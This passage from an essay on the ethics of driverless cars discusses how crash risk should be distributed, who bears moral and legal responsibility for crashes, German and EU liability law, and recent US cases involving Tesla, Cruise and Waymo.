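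A car would need to know a great deal to apply the principle properly. A blind passenger with no bus service had fewer alternatives than a commuter who could have taken the train, and a child who runs into the road is less responsible than an adult who does the same. Kauppinen accepts this difficulty and concludes that, insofar as cars cannot take such facts into account, we have some reason to restrict them or not introduce them.

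That conclusion seems too strong. Human drivers know just as little about the people around them, and a passenger who gives up driving for a safer driverless car has reduced the danger to everyone else. Whether the passenger has created a risk depends on what they would otherwise have done. They probably have if they would have taken the train, but may not have if they would have driven. A rough rule based on the type of road user, with more protection for pedestrians and cyclists, would preserve much of what is attractive in Kauppinen's view without requiring the car to judge anyone's choices.

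### Who answers for a crash

Being responsible for a crash can mean deserving blame, facing punishment, compensating the victim or fixing the fault, and these need not all fall on the same person.

The user is the most familiar candidate for responsibility because we are used to blaming drivers. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue against blaming the user in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). A user could be at fault for failing to intervene only if they could have recognised the danger and reacted in time. People who have not needed to touch the controls for months will not be watching the road closely, and a rare failure gives them little warning. A duty to keep watching would also defeat much of the purpose of the car, since people who are blind, tired or drunk could not use it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin allow such a duty only for a transitional period,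 while cars still need supervision.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that users share some responsibility for taking part in a risky practice, and suggest that all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. If two people make the same trip in the same model and only one of the cars hits a child, the difference is luck, so it would be unfair to make one of them bear the whole cost. The proposal works well for compensation but does little to make future cars safer, because users cannot change the software.

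Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, argue that manufacturers should be accountable for their designs. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that full liability would discourage companies from developing cars that could save many lives. That worry was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now, when Waymo is running driverless taxis despite the prospect of liability claims. Companies can insure themselves and include the cost in the fare, so that passengers share it much as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wanted.

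Blaming an individual programmer rarely makes sense, since many people write the code and managers approve it. An exception might be someone who knew of a dangerous fault and hid it. The owner controls maintenance and updates, and a taxi operator also decides where and in what weather the cars run. A regulator who licenses a car on weak evidence also shares the blame, though victims can usually recover money much more easily from a company.

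### Liability in current law

Michael Decker of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology spoke to the Ethics Commission about responsibility in emerging systems. Under Rule 10 of the resulting code, responsibility moves from the driver to the makers and operators of the system, and to those who decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Under Rule 11, ordinary product liability principles apply, and makers and operators are also expected to monitor the systems they have delivered and improve them where feasible and reasonable.

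In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) says that Germany's 2021 act put the country ahead of the rest of the world in regulating these cars. The act is more traditional than the code on compensation. As with an ordinary car, the registered keeper, usually the owner, must compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault, so a victim does not have to prove what went wrong inside the software. The limit for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million instead of €5 million. The keeper's insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

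The act also creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres that it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down truck. Supervisors are less open to blame than drivers, because they do not have to watch the road continuously and the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop without help. They could be at fault for ignoring a warning, but could hardly be blamed for a collision that unfolded in a second. The arrangement fits Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's point fairly well.

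A new European directive on product liability, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It allows courts to presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, which should considerably help anyone suing over a planning algorithm.

In the United States, the division of blame depends heavily on whether a human was driving. With a level 2 system such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver can share the blame with the manufacturer, but a level 4 taxi has no driver. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash to a Tesla driver who had looked away to find a dropped phone while using Autopilot. It assigned the other 33% to Tesla and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

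An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows what can happen instead. A human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise reportedly settled with her for at least $8 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report about the accident, not for how the car drove.

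Even ordinary traffic offences have been difficult to penalise. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead.

Lawsuits and notices deal with one event at a time, so they are a poor way to control how a fleet distributes risk. A cyclist hit by a driverless car can ask a court whether that car was defective, but will struggle to show that thousands of cars pass cyclists slightly too closely to stay away from trucks, because each pass looks normal and most end safely. A regulator could detect this pattern by requiring companies to report injuries and passing distances separately for occupants, cyclists and pedestrians, and could make a licence depend on the results for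 each group.
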